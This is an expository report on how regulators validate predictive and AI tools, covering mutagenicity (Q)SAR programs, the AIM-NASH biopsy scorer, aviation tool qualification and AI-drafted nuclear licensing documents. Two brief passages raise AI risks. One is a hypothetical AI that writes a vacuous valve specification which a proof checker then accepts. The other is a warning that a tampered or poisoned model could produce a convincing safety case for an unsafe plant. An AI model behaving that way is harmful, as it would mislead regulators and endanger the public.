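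A company first searches for existing test results on each impurity. If there are none, it runs two programs that predict the result of an Ames test from the chemical's structure. One program applies rules written by experts, who have identified fragments of molecules that tend to cause mutations (structural alerts). The other is statistical, a learned model fitted to past Ames results. Toxicologists call both kinds (Q)SAR models, for (quantitative) structure-activity relationship. The company then puts the impurity in one of five classes:

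| Class | What the company knows | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The impurity causes mutations and cancer | Keeps it below a limit calculated for that chemical |
| 2 | It causes mutations, but nobody has tested whether it causes cancer | Keeps it below a general limit |
| 3 | It has an alert unrelated to the drug's own structure, and no test data | Applies the general limit or runs an Ames test |
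| 4 | It shares its alert with the drug or a related compound that tested negative | Treats it as an ordinary impurity |
| 5 | It has no alert, or has one but test data show it is harmless | Treats it as an ordinary impurity |

The prediction replaces the test in class 5. If neither program raises an alert, EMA considers this sufficient and recommends no further testing.

An expert can review any of the predictions, which matters most when they conflict or are inconclusive. The expert may overrule a program but has to give a reason, for example that the suspicious fragment also occurs in similar chemicals that tested negative. If a program reports that a structure is outside the range it can assess, EMA's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers on assessment and control* requires the company to provide further support before using class 5, such as a comparison with similar laboratory-tested chemicals.

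A laboratory result overrides a prediction. If a program raises an alert for an impurity, a negative result in a properly conducted Ames test moves the impurity to class 5, and a positive result moves it to class 2. A company that can't get the amount of a class 2 impurity below the limit should test the chemical in animals.

### The dose limit and its gap

The general limit for long-term treatment is 1.5 micrograms a day. It rests on a simple formula:

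extra lifetime risk of cancer = 0.5 × dose / TD₅₀

TD₅₀ is the daily dose at which half the animals in a study develop tumours. A dose of TD₅₀ / 50,000 corresponds to a risk of 1 in 100,000. A limit of 1.5 micrograms a day therefore keeps the risk at or below that level for any chemical with a TD₅₀ equivalent to 75 milligrams a day or more in a person. Some families of chemicals, including the nitrosamines, are much more potent and need lower limits.

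The formula assumes that risk depends on the total lifetime dose, so the limit is higher for shorter treatments: 10 micrograms a day for up to ten years, 20 for up to a year and 120 for up to a month. EMA calls the risk figure highly hypothetical and expects the real increase in cancer to be much smaller.

This limit protects patients only from impurities that the programs flag. A mutagen (a chemical that causes mutations) that both programs clear counts as an ordinary impurity. In a drug taken at 500 milligrams a day, an ordinary impurity can make up 0.15% of the dose, or 750 micrograms, before it needs safety studies of its own. That is 500 times the limit for mutagens. By the same formula, a chemical with a risk of 1 in 100,000 at 1.5 micrograms would have a risk of 1 in 200 at 750 micrograms, though few missed mutagens would be both that potent and present in that amount.

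The programs also can't assess an impurity that nobody has thought of. In 2018, regulators learned that some batches of the blood-pressure drug valsartan contained a nitrosamine, which had formed after a manufacturer changed its process years earlier. Either kind of program would have flagged the chemical if given its structure, but the manufacturer had not expected it to form.

### Five principles for validating the programs

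Under M7, both programs should follow principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed in 2004. A model should have:

1. a defined endpoint
2. an unambiguous algorithm
3. a defined domain of applicability
4. appropriate measures of goodness-of-fit, robustness and predictivity
5. a mechanistic interpretation, if possible

The endpoint is the exact result the model predicts, such as "positive in an Ames test"; "toxic" would be too vague. An unambiguous algorithm lets someone else reproduce the prediction. The domain of applicability is roughly what engineers call the validation domain, here a range of chemical structures. The fourth principle separates how well a model fits its training data from how well it predicts new chemicals. Robustness means that small changes in the training data don't change the predictions much.

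The words "if possible" allow a purely statistical model to qualify without an explanation of how a chemical damages DNA. In M7, the rule-based program supplies much of that explanation, which is a good reason to require both kinds of model. The principles set no minimum accuracy, so a regulator still has to decide what accuracy is sufficient. They also apply well beyond drugs, and the UK Committee on Mutagenicity's *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity* lists them among the general guidance for such models.

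### A blind test with 12,140 chemicals

In 2014, Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences began the Ames/QSAR International Challenge Project to measure how well the programs work. The institute had Ames results for 12,140 chemicals that developers had never used to build their models. Twelve developers entered 17 programs. The institute ran the challenge in three phases and released the results between them so that developers could improve their programs.

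Most programs ended with a sensitivity above 50%, meaning they flagged more than half of the mutagens. Their accuracy, the share of all chemicals they classified correctly, was as high as 80%. The institute noted that 80% almost equals the rate at which laboratories reproduce each other's Ames results.

However, only about one in seven of the chemicals was a mutagen, so a program that labelled every chemical harmless would have been right about 86% of the time. Sensitivity and specificity (the share of harmless chemicals that a program correctly labels harmless) are more informative than accuracy. On these chemicals, a program with 80% accuracy and 55% sensitivity has a specificity of about 84%.

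Using two programs helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a company might run two programs on 1,000 chemicals, of which 143 are mutagens, with each program missing 45% of mutagens and correctly clearing 84% of harmless chemicals. If their errors are independent, both programs miss 143 × 0.45² ≈ 29 mutagens and both clear 857 × 0.84² ≈ 605 harmless chemicals, so about 5% of the chemicals cleared by both are mutagens. If they always make the same errors, they miss 64 mutagens and clear 720 harmless chemicals, which raises that share to about 8%. The real share is probably between these two, because experts write rules from many of the same test results that developers use to fit statistical models.

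Expert review can improve on this. *Use of in silico systems and expert knowledge for structure-based assessment* (2013) compares results from surveys of American and European drug companies. Most companies used a rule-based program, and at every company at least 78% of the chemicals the program cleared were in fact negative. Adding an expert or another program often raised this above 90%. The companies reported these figures for their own chemicals, so the figures are weaker evidence than the Japanese blind test.

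The institute ran another challenge from 2020 to 2022, with 21 teams. Overall performance was no better than before, although teams that had taken part in the earlier challenge had higher sensitivity than newcomers.

### An AI system that scores liver biopsies

In metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, formerly NASH), fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Drug trials for MASH often use liver biopsies to decide who can enrol and whether the drug has worked. A pathologist gives each biopsy four scores: fat from 0 to 3, inflammation from 0 to 3, ballooning (swollen, damaged cells) from 0 to 2, and fibrosis (scarring) from 0 to 4. Pathologists often disagree on these scores. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) includes a comparison in which two pathologists gave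 the same inflammation score only 45% of the time.

The Boston company PathAI developed AIM-NASH to make biopsy scoring more consistent. The company trained neural networks to mark each feature in an image of the biopsy, using 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists. Other networks, trained on scores from ten pathologists, convert the marked image into scores. During training, these networks estimated how much each pathologist tended to score high or low, so that the final system could leave out those biases.

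EMA defined the permitted use narrowly. AIM-NASH may be used as "an aid to a single central pathologist" in phase 2 and phase 3 trials of MASH drugs, to enroll patients and to judge biopsy-based outcomes. The pathologist must check that the sample is usable, look for other findings and "take an active role" by accepting or rejecting each score. EMA also specifies that slides should be scanned with the Aperio AT2 scanner.

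The pathologist has less freedom in practice than this suggests. In the workflow that EMA reviewed, the pathologist accepts any AI score within one point of their own. A difference of two points sends the biopsy to another pathologist, and if the two can't agree, the first one's score is final. PathAI wanted to limit individual bias, a reasonable aim given how much pathologists vary. But many trials count an improvement of one fibrosis stage as a success, so the AI's score stands even when it differs from the pathologist's by that much. In the main validation study, pathologists differed from AIM-NASH by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in fewer than 2%.

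### The validation studies

The main study used 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials. Two expert pathologists scored each biopsy, with a third to settle disagreements, and the resulting score served as the reference. PathAI compared the reference with scores from individual pathologists working alone and from pathologists using AIM-NASH.

It measured agreement with a statistic called weighted kappa:

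kappa = 1 − (average disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures agreement between two sets of scores, from 0 for the agreement expected by chance to 1 for perfect agreement. If the scores differ by 0.4 points on average and would differ by 1 point by chance alone, kappa is 0.6. PathAI's target was for AIM-NASH users to have a kappa no more than 0.1 below that of pathologists working alone, even at the unfavourable end of the 95% confidence interval.

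| Feature | Pathologists alone | Pathologists with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

AIM-NASH met the target for all four features and did clearly better on inflammation and ballooning, which pathologists find hardest to score consistently. The last column shows that the pathologists' review made almost no difference to average accuracy, partly because they had to accept most of the scores. The review is mainly useful for catching unusual cases, such as a poor sample or a different disease, which an average would hardly show.

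Comparing AIM-NASH with individual pathologists was a fairly easy test, because AIM-NASH with one pathologist is meant to replace a panel. After EMA raised this, PathAI also compared AIM-NASH with a panel's combined scores. AIM-NASH stayed within the 0.1 margin but did slightly worse than the panel.

Some other results missed their targets:

- **Different scanners.** When three sites scanned the same slides, AIM-NASH gave matching scores 85% to 91% of the time, depending on the feature. PathAI had aimed to show that agreement was above 85%, but could do so only for ballooning.
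- **Highlighted areas.** AIM-NASH can colour the parts of an image where it has found each feature. For ballooning, the success rate was 87%, but the confidence interval extended below the required 85%, so the study formally failed.
- **Mild disease.** On separating the two lowest fibrosis stages from the rest, AIM-NASH users did 0.042 worse than pathologists alone, with a confidence interval reaching 0.129 worse. Fewer than 1% of the biopsies had no fibrosis at all.

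EMA accepted the system anyway. It reasoned that pathologists' readings differ from one another even more often than AIM-NASH's differ between scanners, and that a pathologist would still look at every slide. It also noted that AIM-NASH was better at recognising the middle stages of fibrosis, from which most trials recruit, but worse at excluding patients who weren't at those stages; more patients would therefore qualify for a trial.

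PathAI also rescored biopsies from finished trials using AIM-NASH without a pathologist. In a trial of the drug pegbelfermin, the benefit was statistically significant with AIM-NASH's scores but not with the original ones. In a trial of semaglutide, the lower doses looked less effective than they had with the original scores. For resmetirom, the conclusions did not change. EMA found it reassuring that the changes went in both directions. But the pegbelfermin result shows that the choice of scoring method can determine whether a trial succeeds, and no measurement could establish which score was right.

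Every figure here is a comparison of one opinion with another. The judgments of a panel of pathologists are far less accurate than the measurements that Aldieri and colleagues want as true values.

### Changes to the model and the FDA's decision

EMA's acceptance covers only the locked version of AIM-NASH that it reviewed. PathAI can correct or improve the software, but a major change may require a new qualification. EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification, so any company that uses AIM-NASH in a trial must document all later changes, including minor ones, when it applies to sell its drug. The agency was concerned that small changes could add up, and that accuracy could decline as laboratories change their equipment and patients change. It wants companies to report on the system's continuing performance, but concedes that nobody has yet found a satisfactory way to manage this.

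On 8 December 2025, the FDA qualified its first AI tool for drug development, AIM-NASH. According to FDA (2025), pathologists using the tool agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did, and they remain "fully responsible for final interpretation". PathAI had first met the FDA about the tool nearly six years earlier, in January 2020, according to documents published by EMA.

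Drug companies can use AIM-NASH for its qualified purpose without having the FDA review it again each time (PathAI, 2025). This resembles the NRC's approval of reactor codes more than the FAA's practice of approving only data. PathAI advertises AIM-NASH as "100% repeatable" and as accurate as a consensus of pathologists. The first claim is true when the software analyses the same image again, but not when someone rescans the slide. The second is somewhat overstated, given the slightly lower agreement in the panel comparison.

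### Seven steps for AI in drug submissions

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) proposes a general method for judging such models. It covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery, as well as uses that only save work, such as drafting a submission, if they don't affect patients or the reliability of a study.

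One of the FDA's examples is a drug that occasionally causes a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants a learned model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. It would work through seven steps:

1. **Define the question.** Which participants are at low risk and don't need to stay in hospital?
2. **Define the context of use.** The model alone would decide who goes home.
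3. **Assess the model risk.** Influence is high because nothing else informs the decision, and the consequence is high because a participant could have the reaction at home. The risk is therefore high.
4. **Plan how to establish credibility.** The company describes the model, its training data and how it will test the model on independent data. It should choose performance measures that suit the question, with confidence intervals, and discuss the plan with the FDA before starting.
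5. **Carry out the plan.**
6. **Document the results,** including any departures from the plan.
7. **Decide whether the model is adequate.** If it isn't, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, collect more data, add safeguards, change the model or give up on this use.

The ideas behind the first three steps come from V&V 40. The fourth step replaces that standard's checks on equations and numerical error with questions about data and training, which partly fills the gap in the FDA's device guidance. But the FDA sets no numerical thresholds, so in the hospital example the company and the agency would still have to agree on how many high-risk participants may be wrongly sent home because of the model's predictions.

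Under the same grading, a vial-filling example in the draft is medium risk. An AI system checks the fill level of every vial, and an error could harm a patient, but staff also measure a sample from each batch before release. The company can lower the risk by keeping a physical check, even if the model is no better.

The guidance still appears to be a draft as of December 2026. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. Because of an executive order, the FDA now lists its collection of AI documents under the name "Super Intelligence" (FDA, 2026).

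In January 2026 the FDA and EMA jointly published ten principles for good AI practice in drug development. They include a clear context of use, performance checks proportionate to risk, documented data and maintenance over the model's life. The principles are too general to show whether a particular model is good enough, but a company can now expect both agencies to start from similar questions. RAPS's *DIA* reports that officials from both agencies told an industry meeting in Philadelphia that international collaboration is influencing their AI policies.

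### How far this applies to aircraft and reactors

An error in an aircraft or reactor can kill many people at once. A drug can also harm many people, though less visibly. If ten million people took a drug that added a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000, the M7 formula would predict 100 extra cancers. Nobody could distinguish them from other cancers, because more than one person in three develops cancer anyway. There are therefore reasons besides the size of the possible harm to be cautious about using these cases as precedents.

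A bigger difference is the amount of data. Developers of mutation models can train them on thousands of Ames tests and check the predictions against thousands more, whereas aircraft manufacturers break very few full-size wings, and the designs differ. Even with that much data, many of the programs in the Japanese challenge missed nearly half of the mutagens. A method that missed that share of weak wings could not replace a test. Drug regulators can tolerate this miss rate because most impurities are harmless and present in small amounts, and because a laboratory can settle a doubtful case with a fairly cheap test.

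Averaging reduces AIM-NASH's random error in a trial. If the error on one biopsy has a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in the average score of 300 patients has a standard deviation of 1/√300, or about 0.06 points. Trials also compare treated patients with a placebo group, so a tendency to score everyone too high largely cancels out, unless the drug changes the tissue in a way that makes the software score it wrongly. An error in a wing's predicted strength doesn't average out, and there is no placebo group to cancel a bias.

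Some of the safeguards would still work. A regulator could define the use of a learned load model as narrowly as EMA did for AIM-NASH, naming the software version, the family of aircraft and the source of the input data. It could also require two different kinds of model, and a physical test whenever either one predicts a problem. For reactor fuel, the two models could be a vendor's established formula and a neural network, though models fitted to the same experiments may share errors.

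The dose limit also has an equivalent in engineering. A reactor could run at reduced power, or an aircraft could fly at a lower maximum weight, until tests had confirmed a prediction. Under M7, however, a company no longer has to apply the strict limit once both programs predict that an impurity is not mutagenic. An engineering regulator that copied the scheme should keep the restriction until tests confirm that the design is safe, even if both models predict that it is.

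## Software tools and AI-written documents in certification

Programs write and check much of the software on modern aircraft, so aviation regulators have long had to decide when to rely on a program's output. The rules are in DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, and its companion DO-330, which covers tools. The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE developed both. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* is based on DO-178C and largely matches the FAA's guidance.

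In these standards, a tool is a program that developers use while making the aircraft's software but that does not run on the aircraft. Tool qualification is the process of showing that developers can rely on the tool for certification credit. In *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, the testing company LDRA quotes DO-178C's aim that the tool should give at least as much confidence as the work it replaces.

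### When a tool needs qualification

A developer must qualify a tool only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires, and nobody verifies the tool's output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains this rule in reply to drone developers' complaints that qualification limited their choice of tools. The forum is a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, and its papers are not official policy.

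A compiler turns programmers' source code into the machine code that runs on the aircraft, so a faulty compiler could put an error into every flight computer. Yet aerospace projects typically use compilers without qualifying them, because developers test the compiled program anyway.

If a tool does need qualification, the amount of work depends on what its errors could do and on the software's level, from A (the most severe) to D. There are five tool qualification levels (TQLs), and TQL-1 is the strictest. The slides *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards* give the level for each combination:

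| Criterion | What the tool does | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produces part of the aircraft's software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | Could miss an error, and the developer also uses its result to justify dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | Could miss an error in the one check it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

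Suppose a company is writing level A software for a flight-control computer. Its engineers draw the control logic as diagrams, and a program converts them into source code. If nobody compares the code with the diagrams, the program falls under criterion 1, and the company has to qualify it at TQL-1 by meeting 76 objectives. If engineers independently check all the code against the diagrams, the program needs no qualification. The company can therefore choose between qualifying the tool and checking its output.

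A program that checks whether source code follows the company's coding rules falls under criterion 3 because it can miss a violation but can't add an error to the aircraft. Criterion 3 tools are qualified at TQL-5, which has only 14 objectives and requires no evidence of how the tool was developed.

Criterion 2 applies when a company uses a tool's results to justify skipping other checks. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that DO-178C relies on several successive checks to catch errors. If a company uses a tool to prove that no calculation in the code can overflow, then leaves out some of the tests for overflow, it relies on one check instead of two. For levels A and B, the standard therefore requires more evidence about the tool. A company that can't supply this evidence can still qualify the tool at TQL-5 and run the tests.

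An AI coding assistant fits this scheme easily as long as engineers review its code. Without review, it would need to be qualified at TQL-1 for level A software. It is hard to see how a language model could meet that standard, because TQL-1 requires much the same discipline for a tool as DO-178C does for aircraft software, and neural networks already fit DO-178C badly. In another paper, the Forum for Aeronautical Software adds that at TQL-1 to TQL-4, any unverified tool used to build the tool also needs qualification, which would presumably include the software that trained the model.

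TQL-5 looks more achievable for an AI that only checks code, since the company can treat the tool as a black box. But black-box tests are convincing only if the tool behaves on new inputs as it did on the tested ones, and that is in doubt for a language model.

DO-178C applies to software development, so a learned model that predicts wing loads is not a tool as the standard uses the term. Pothon notes that the drafting committee made DO-330 independent of aviation so that other industries could adopt it with their own criteria. A regulator of structures or reactors could adopt it this way. The most useful part to borrow would be the question of who verifies the output.

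### Proofs that need no trust in their author

The verifier can be a program. From 2014 to 2016, NASA funded a study of this idea, led by the avionics company Rockwell Collins and described in NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*. The study examined model checkers, which are programs that try to prove that a design can never reach a forbidden state. Model checkers are complicated, and a mistake in one could make an unsafe design appear safe.

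In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues first prepared a trial qualification package for a model checker called Kind 2. They then tried having Kind 2 write out its proofs, so that they could qualify a much simpler program that only checks proofs, and they report that this was feasible.

Mebsout and Tinelli's *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems* uses a toy program that shows why checking is simpler than proving. The program keeps a number c, which starts at 1. At every later step it reads two inputs, a and b, and sets c to the larger of the old c and a + b. The claim is that c is positive whenever a and b are.

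Nobody can test every possible sequence of inputs. But a proof needs only a helpful intermediate statement, such as "c is at least 1", and a checker then has three things to confirm:

1. The statement is true at the start, because c is 1.
2. If it is true before a step, it is true afterwards, because c never gets smaller.
3. The claim follows from it, because any number that is at least 1 is positive.

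For a real design, finding such a statement can take a long search by several algorithms. The checker runs the same three checks however the statement was found. An AI could have guessed it, and a bad guess would fail one of the checks. Engineers can therefore accept a proof written by an AI they don't trust, provided that they trust the checker.

They have accepted a formal statement about a mathematical description of the design. Kind 2 works on a translation of the design into logic, and a faulty translation would lead to a valid proof about the wrong design. To address this, Mebsout and Tinelli have a second program, written by a different team in a different programming language, make its own translation. Kind 2 then proves that the two translations behave alike. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct translation. Both teams could have made the same mistake.

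The statement may also fail to express what the engineers meant. Suppose they ask an AI to formalise and prove the requirement that a relief valve opens whenever the pressure is too high. The AI writes a rule that applies only when the pressure is both above 160 bar and below 150. That can never happen, so the rule holds for every design, even one with no valve, and the checker accepts the proof. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, warns that engineers can't accept specifications written by language models without checking them. Someone has to read the statement, but it is usually much shorter than the proof.

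Even a correct statement covers only what is in the description. Engineers might prove that a reactor's protection software always sends a shutdown signal when the pressure reading falls below the setpoint. That proof is useful, but it doesn't protect against a sensor that has drifted or a setpoint based on a poor accident calculation. The operator still needs calibrations and experiments to catch those errors.

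### Why predictions are harder to check

If a neural network predicts that a beam will sag by 2 mm, a checker has no steps to verify. An engineer can test the prediction by loading the beam or running a simulation already validated by experiments, but the network was meant to save that expense.

Surrogates for physics simulations are a partial exception. If a network predicts the stress at every point in a metal part, a simple program can check whether the forces balance everywhere. The check takes much less computing than solving the equations from scratch and would expose many of the network's errors, but not mistakes in the equations or the assumed loads.

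Predictions of failure are also easier to check than predictions of safety. If a learned model predicts that a particular gust will overload a wing, engineers can run that one case through a validated simulation, whereas they would have to simulate every gust to check a prediction that none will.

### Language models in nuclear licensing

A reactor licence application can run to thousands of pages, and companies have started to draft parts of such documents with language models. The programme for a September 2025 workshop, in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*, listed a talk by Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, on their joint work to speed up licensing. It also listed talks by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on a system for building permit applications and by the company Nuclearn on the paperwork plants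 prepare to decide whether a change needs NRC approval.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes several more projects in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). Westinghouse has trained a model called bertha on its own nuclear data to help with licensing. Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, is working with Microsoft on licensing reactors for use at sea. An OpenAI model analyses past licensing documents to help engineers more quickly draft new ones that are "ready for review and refinement".

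Microsoft's examples are modest. In one, a user asks the model to describe an image from a licence renewal application. In another, the user asks it to adapt a table of permits to a project in Pennsylvania. The AI Now Institute objects that anyone who needed this help would not be qualified to work on a licence. That is fair criticism of the first example, but in the second, the model could save a qualified engineer from retyping the table.

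The regulator is also trying AI, and the same workshop programme included a talk by NRC staff on using it to review requests to run a reactor at higher power (power uprates). If an applicant and a reviewer both rely on similar language models, the reviewer's model may miss what the applicant's model left out. The two programs that drug companies use to predict mutations have the same weakness when they are trained on the same test results.

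### Missing error rates

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for AI-written licensing documents. The AI Now Institute relies on general tests instead. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions correctly. The institute contrasts this with the 95% to 99% reliability expected of nuclear systems.

The comparison is weak. OpenAI chose those questions because they were hard for its earlier model GPT-4. The models also had to answer from memory, whereas a licensing system can consult the plant's documents. The models tested date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. The 95% to 99% figure describes equipment, not text. The accuracy of AI-written applications is therefore unknown.

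Even a low error rate would not be enough to make a safety report reliable. If a report contains 5,000 factual statements and 99% of them are correct, 50 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 90% of those errors miss five, and the potential harm depends on which errors they miss.

Companies could measure how well their reviewers catch errors by secretly planting some in a draft. If reviewers find 32 of 40 planted errors, or 80%, and also find 16 real ones, the draft probably contained about 16 / 0.8 = 20 real errors, so about four remain. This estimate is good only if the real errors are about as easy to spot as the planted ones, and a hazard that the draft never mentions is harder to notice than a wrong number.

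One way to reduce errors in AI-written documents is to have the model draft from a database. In *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026) consider the risk of invented content unacceptable if a language model works alone on safety documents for car electronics. They propose that the model draft from a knowledge graph, a database that links each requirement to its implementation, its tests and the relevant clause of the standard. They have not tested the idea. It should help prevent references to tests that never took place, but an engineer would still have to judge whether a real test supports the claim it is cited for.

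### The person who signs

The NRC has long required an applicant, or an officer authorised to act for it, to sign a reactor licence application under oath or affirmation. 10 CFR 50.9 also requires the information in the application to be complete and accurate in all material respects. These duties are the same whether a person or a language model wrote the text. The NRC does not appear to have added any requirement specific to AI-written text, though the AI guidance its working group recommended in 2025 could include one.

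The signature gives the company a strong reason to have the document checked, but the NRC can't tell from it how thorough the check was. An officer who signs thousands of pages has to rely on other people to read them. Britain's ONR asks operators to disclose where they used AI, which at least lets an inspector read those parts more closely.

### The AI Now Institute's objections

The institute's best argument is that licensing is meant to ensure that the people responsible for a reactor understand its risks and control them, and that the documents record that understanding. If so, a company could submit a flawless AI-written safety case and still not know why its plant was safe. Its staff would then be less able to respond when something unexpected happened.

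This applies most to the safety argument itself and hardly at all to tables and cross-references. Consultants produced the same result without AI when they wrote safety cases for aircraft they had never examined, a practice criticised after the Nimrod accident.

The other main objection is that AI-written documents are hard to review. People tend to trust automated output more than other sources (automation bias), and a fluent text with small errors is hard to correct. The institute expects a careful review to take longer than writing the document without AI. It cites a study from early 2025 in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools. The study is poor evidence about licensing today because those tools are now out of date and programming is a different job.

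The institute has better support from a 2025 NASA literature review by Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman. They found no evidence that language models can write suitable safety arguments, and no studies of how automation affects the people who supervise the work. They did not think further training on safety documents would solve the problem, because text that resembles old arguments won't reveal new ways for an argument to be wrong. They concluded that using a language model changes what the human does, and that the change "might set the human up to fail".

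The institute also warns that an attacker could sabotage a model by tampering with it or its training data, so that it writes a convincing case that an unsafe plant is safe.

Neither the vendors nor the NRC appears to have replied to the report. The vendors generally say that engineers review every draft. Pothon argues for automation more broadly, writing that the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage tools because they can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. Checking thousands of cross-references is probably one of them.

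Under the rule for aviation tools, the vendors' answer depends on how well engineers review the drafts. If they verify everything in a draft, the reliability of the model that wrote it matters little. But automation bias is a reason to doubt that they will find the errors. Companies could address this doubt by measuring the quality of review, for example with the planted errors described above.

The rule is stricter for an AI that reviews a safety case. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, an unqualified checking tool is acceptable only if someone independently confirms the activity that it automates. An engineer can quickly look at any gap the AI reports in the argument, but the only way to confirm a report of no gaps is to search for them. An AI reviewer is therefore useful alongside a human one, but there is not yet a good case for replacing the human.

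The institute has since gone further, calling on the US government in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* to prohibit generative AI in nuclear permitting. Its point about understanding supports keeping people in charge of the safety argument, but a ban would also cover clerical uses, where the case for prohibition is much weaker.

### EASA's position on AI tools

EASA (2026) has proposed extending the aviation tool rule to AI-based tools in approved organisations, which are companies that hold a regulator's approval for work such as designing or maintaining aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) published the proposal as a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities.

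Under the proposal, a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without such a check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Each area of aviation would have its own way of deciding which tools need qualification.

This is broader than DO-178C because it covers any safety-related activity, not just software development. A learned load model would fall under it if a design organisation used the model for such an activity, and so would a language model that drafts compliance reports. The level of qualification would depend partly on how much people rely on the output. That suits evidence better than the grading in learning assurance, EASA's approach to learned software on board aircraft.

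EASA does not specify what counts as full verification. For source code, engineers can cite a set of tests and reviews. For a predicted load, it would presumably mean a measurement or a validated calculation, and for a safety argument it could mean anything from a few hours' reading to a second, independent analysis. EASA warns in the same paper that people may trust AI too much or too little, and that having a human in the loop is not enough by itself.

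The paper contributes to international discussion and creates no obligations. EASA explains its thinking on AI in more detail in its concept paper. EASA (2026) took comments on the latest version until 12 August, and its announcement does not mention engineering tools. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that the concept paper would allow off-the-shelf language models, but only under strict limits on how critical their task is.

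Companies are already working on AI tools before the rules are in place. The programme for EASA's 2025 AI conference (EASA, 2025) included a Lufthansa Group project on a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model and a panel on AI tools in approved organisations. Ryan reports that the 2026 event featured tools to assist with certification.

More detailed standards are being developed. June 2026 workshop slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, list a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. They also give the end of 2026 as the planned publication date for ED-324, the industry standard on learned components in aircraft. Until there is an agreed standard, a company that wants to rely on an AI tool without checking all its output will have to persuade the regulator case by case.

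## Statistical limits on replacing measurements with predictions

A company that can't check everything a model produces can measure a sample and use statistics to judge the rest. How much this proves depends on how the company chose the sample and what it has already used the model for. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) describes how learned surrogates have become a standard way to search large numbers of designs. A manufacturer may therefore use a learned model to pick a design and then offer the same model's prediction as evidence that the design is strong enough.

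Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, show that a model's average accuracy gives little protection in this situation.

### Why the best-looking design disappoints

Average accuracy describes a model's errors across all the designs, but the manufacturer builds only the design with the highest prediction. Suppose there are 1,000 designs, half with a true score of 1 and half with a true score of 0. A model predicts 999 of the scores exactly but predicts 1.1 for one of the designs whose true score is 0. Its R², the usual measure of how well predictions account for the variation in the true values, is about 0.995, where 1 is perfect. The manufacturer still builds a bad design, because 1.1 is the highest prediction.

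Smaller errors cause the same trouble when there are many designs to choose from. Some designs get predictions that are too high and others too low, and the ones with high predictions are more likely to be at the top of the list. Suppose a model predicts strength as a percentage of the required load, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation (σ) of 3 percentage points. If large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, Ma and Zhao prove that the expected overestimate for the best of N designs is at most 2σ√(ln N). For 1,000 designs this is

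2 × 3 × √6.91 ≈ 15.8 points

They also give a minimum for the case in which all the designs are equally good and the errors are independent and normal:

(1 − 1/e) × 3 × 3.09 ≈ 5.9 points

Here 3.09 is the number of standard deviations above its mean that a normal variable exceeds one time in 1,000. The true average in this case is about 9.7 points, and a tighter version of the upper bound gives 11.2 points.

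If all 1,000 designs would break at 96% of the required load, the model would on average predict about 106% for the one it ranks first. That design would appear to pass comfortably, and the prediction error would be about three times the shortfall of the A380's test wing.

The overestimate is smaller when the designs' true strengths differ. If those strengths have a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors are unrelated to strength, the expected overestimate falls to about 2.8 points. Late in a project, however, the remaining candidates tend to be close in strength. A regulator could subtract an allowance for the overestimate, but it would need to know how the errors are distributed among the leading candidates, which often have the fewest measurements.

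### Keeping predictions out of the proof

Ma and Zhao propose that every certified conclusion must rest on real measurements. Predictions may still guide which designs to try, and engineers may train the model on anything, including its own earlier predictions. Ma and Zhao prove that, under this rule, a bad model can waste tests but can't make a certified conclusion less reliable. Similarly, engineers can accept a proof from an AI they don't trust because a separate program checks it.

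The number of measurements needed depends on what the manufacturer wants to prove. In one experiment, proving that a choice was within 5% of the best of 1,152 options took an average of about 480,000 noisy measurements. A regulator only needs to know that the chosen design is good enough, which may take a single test.

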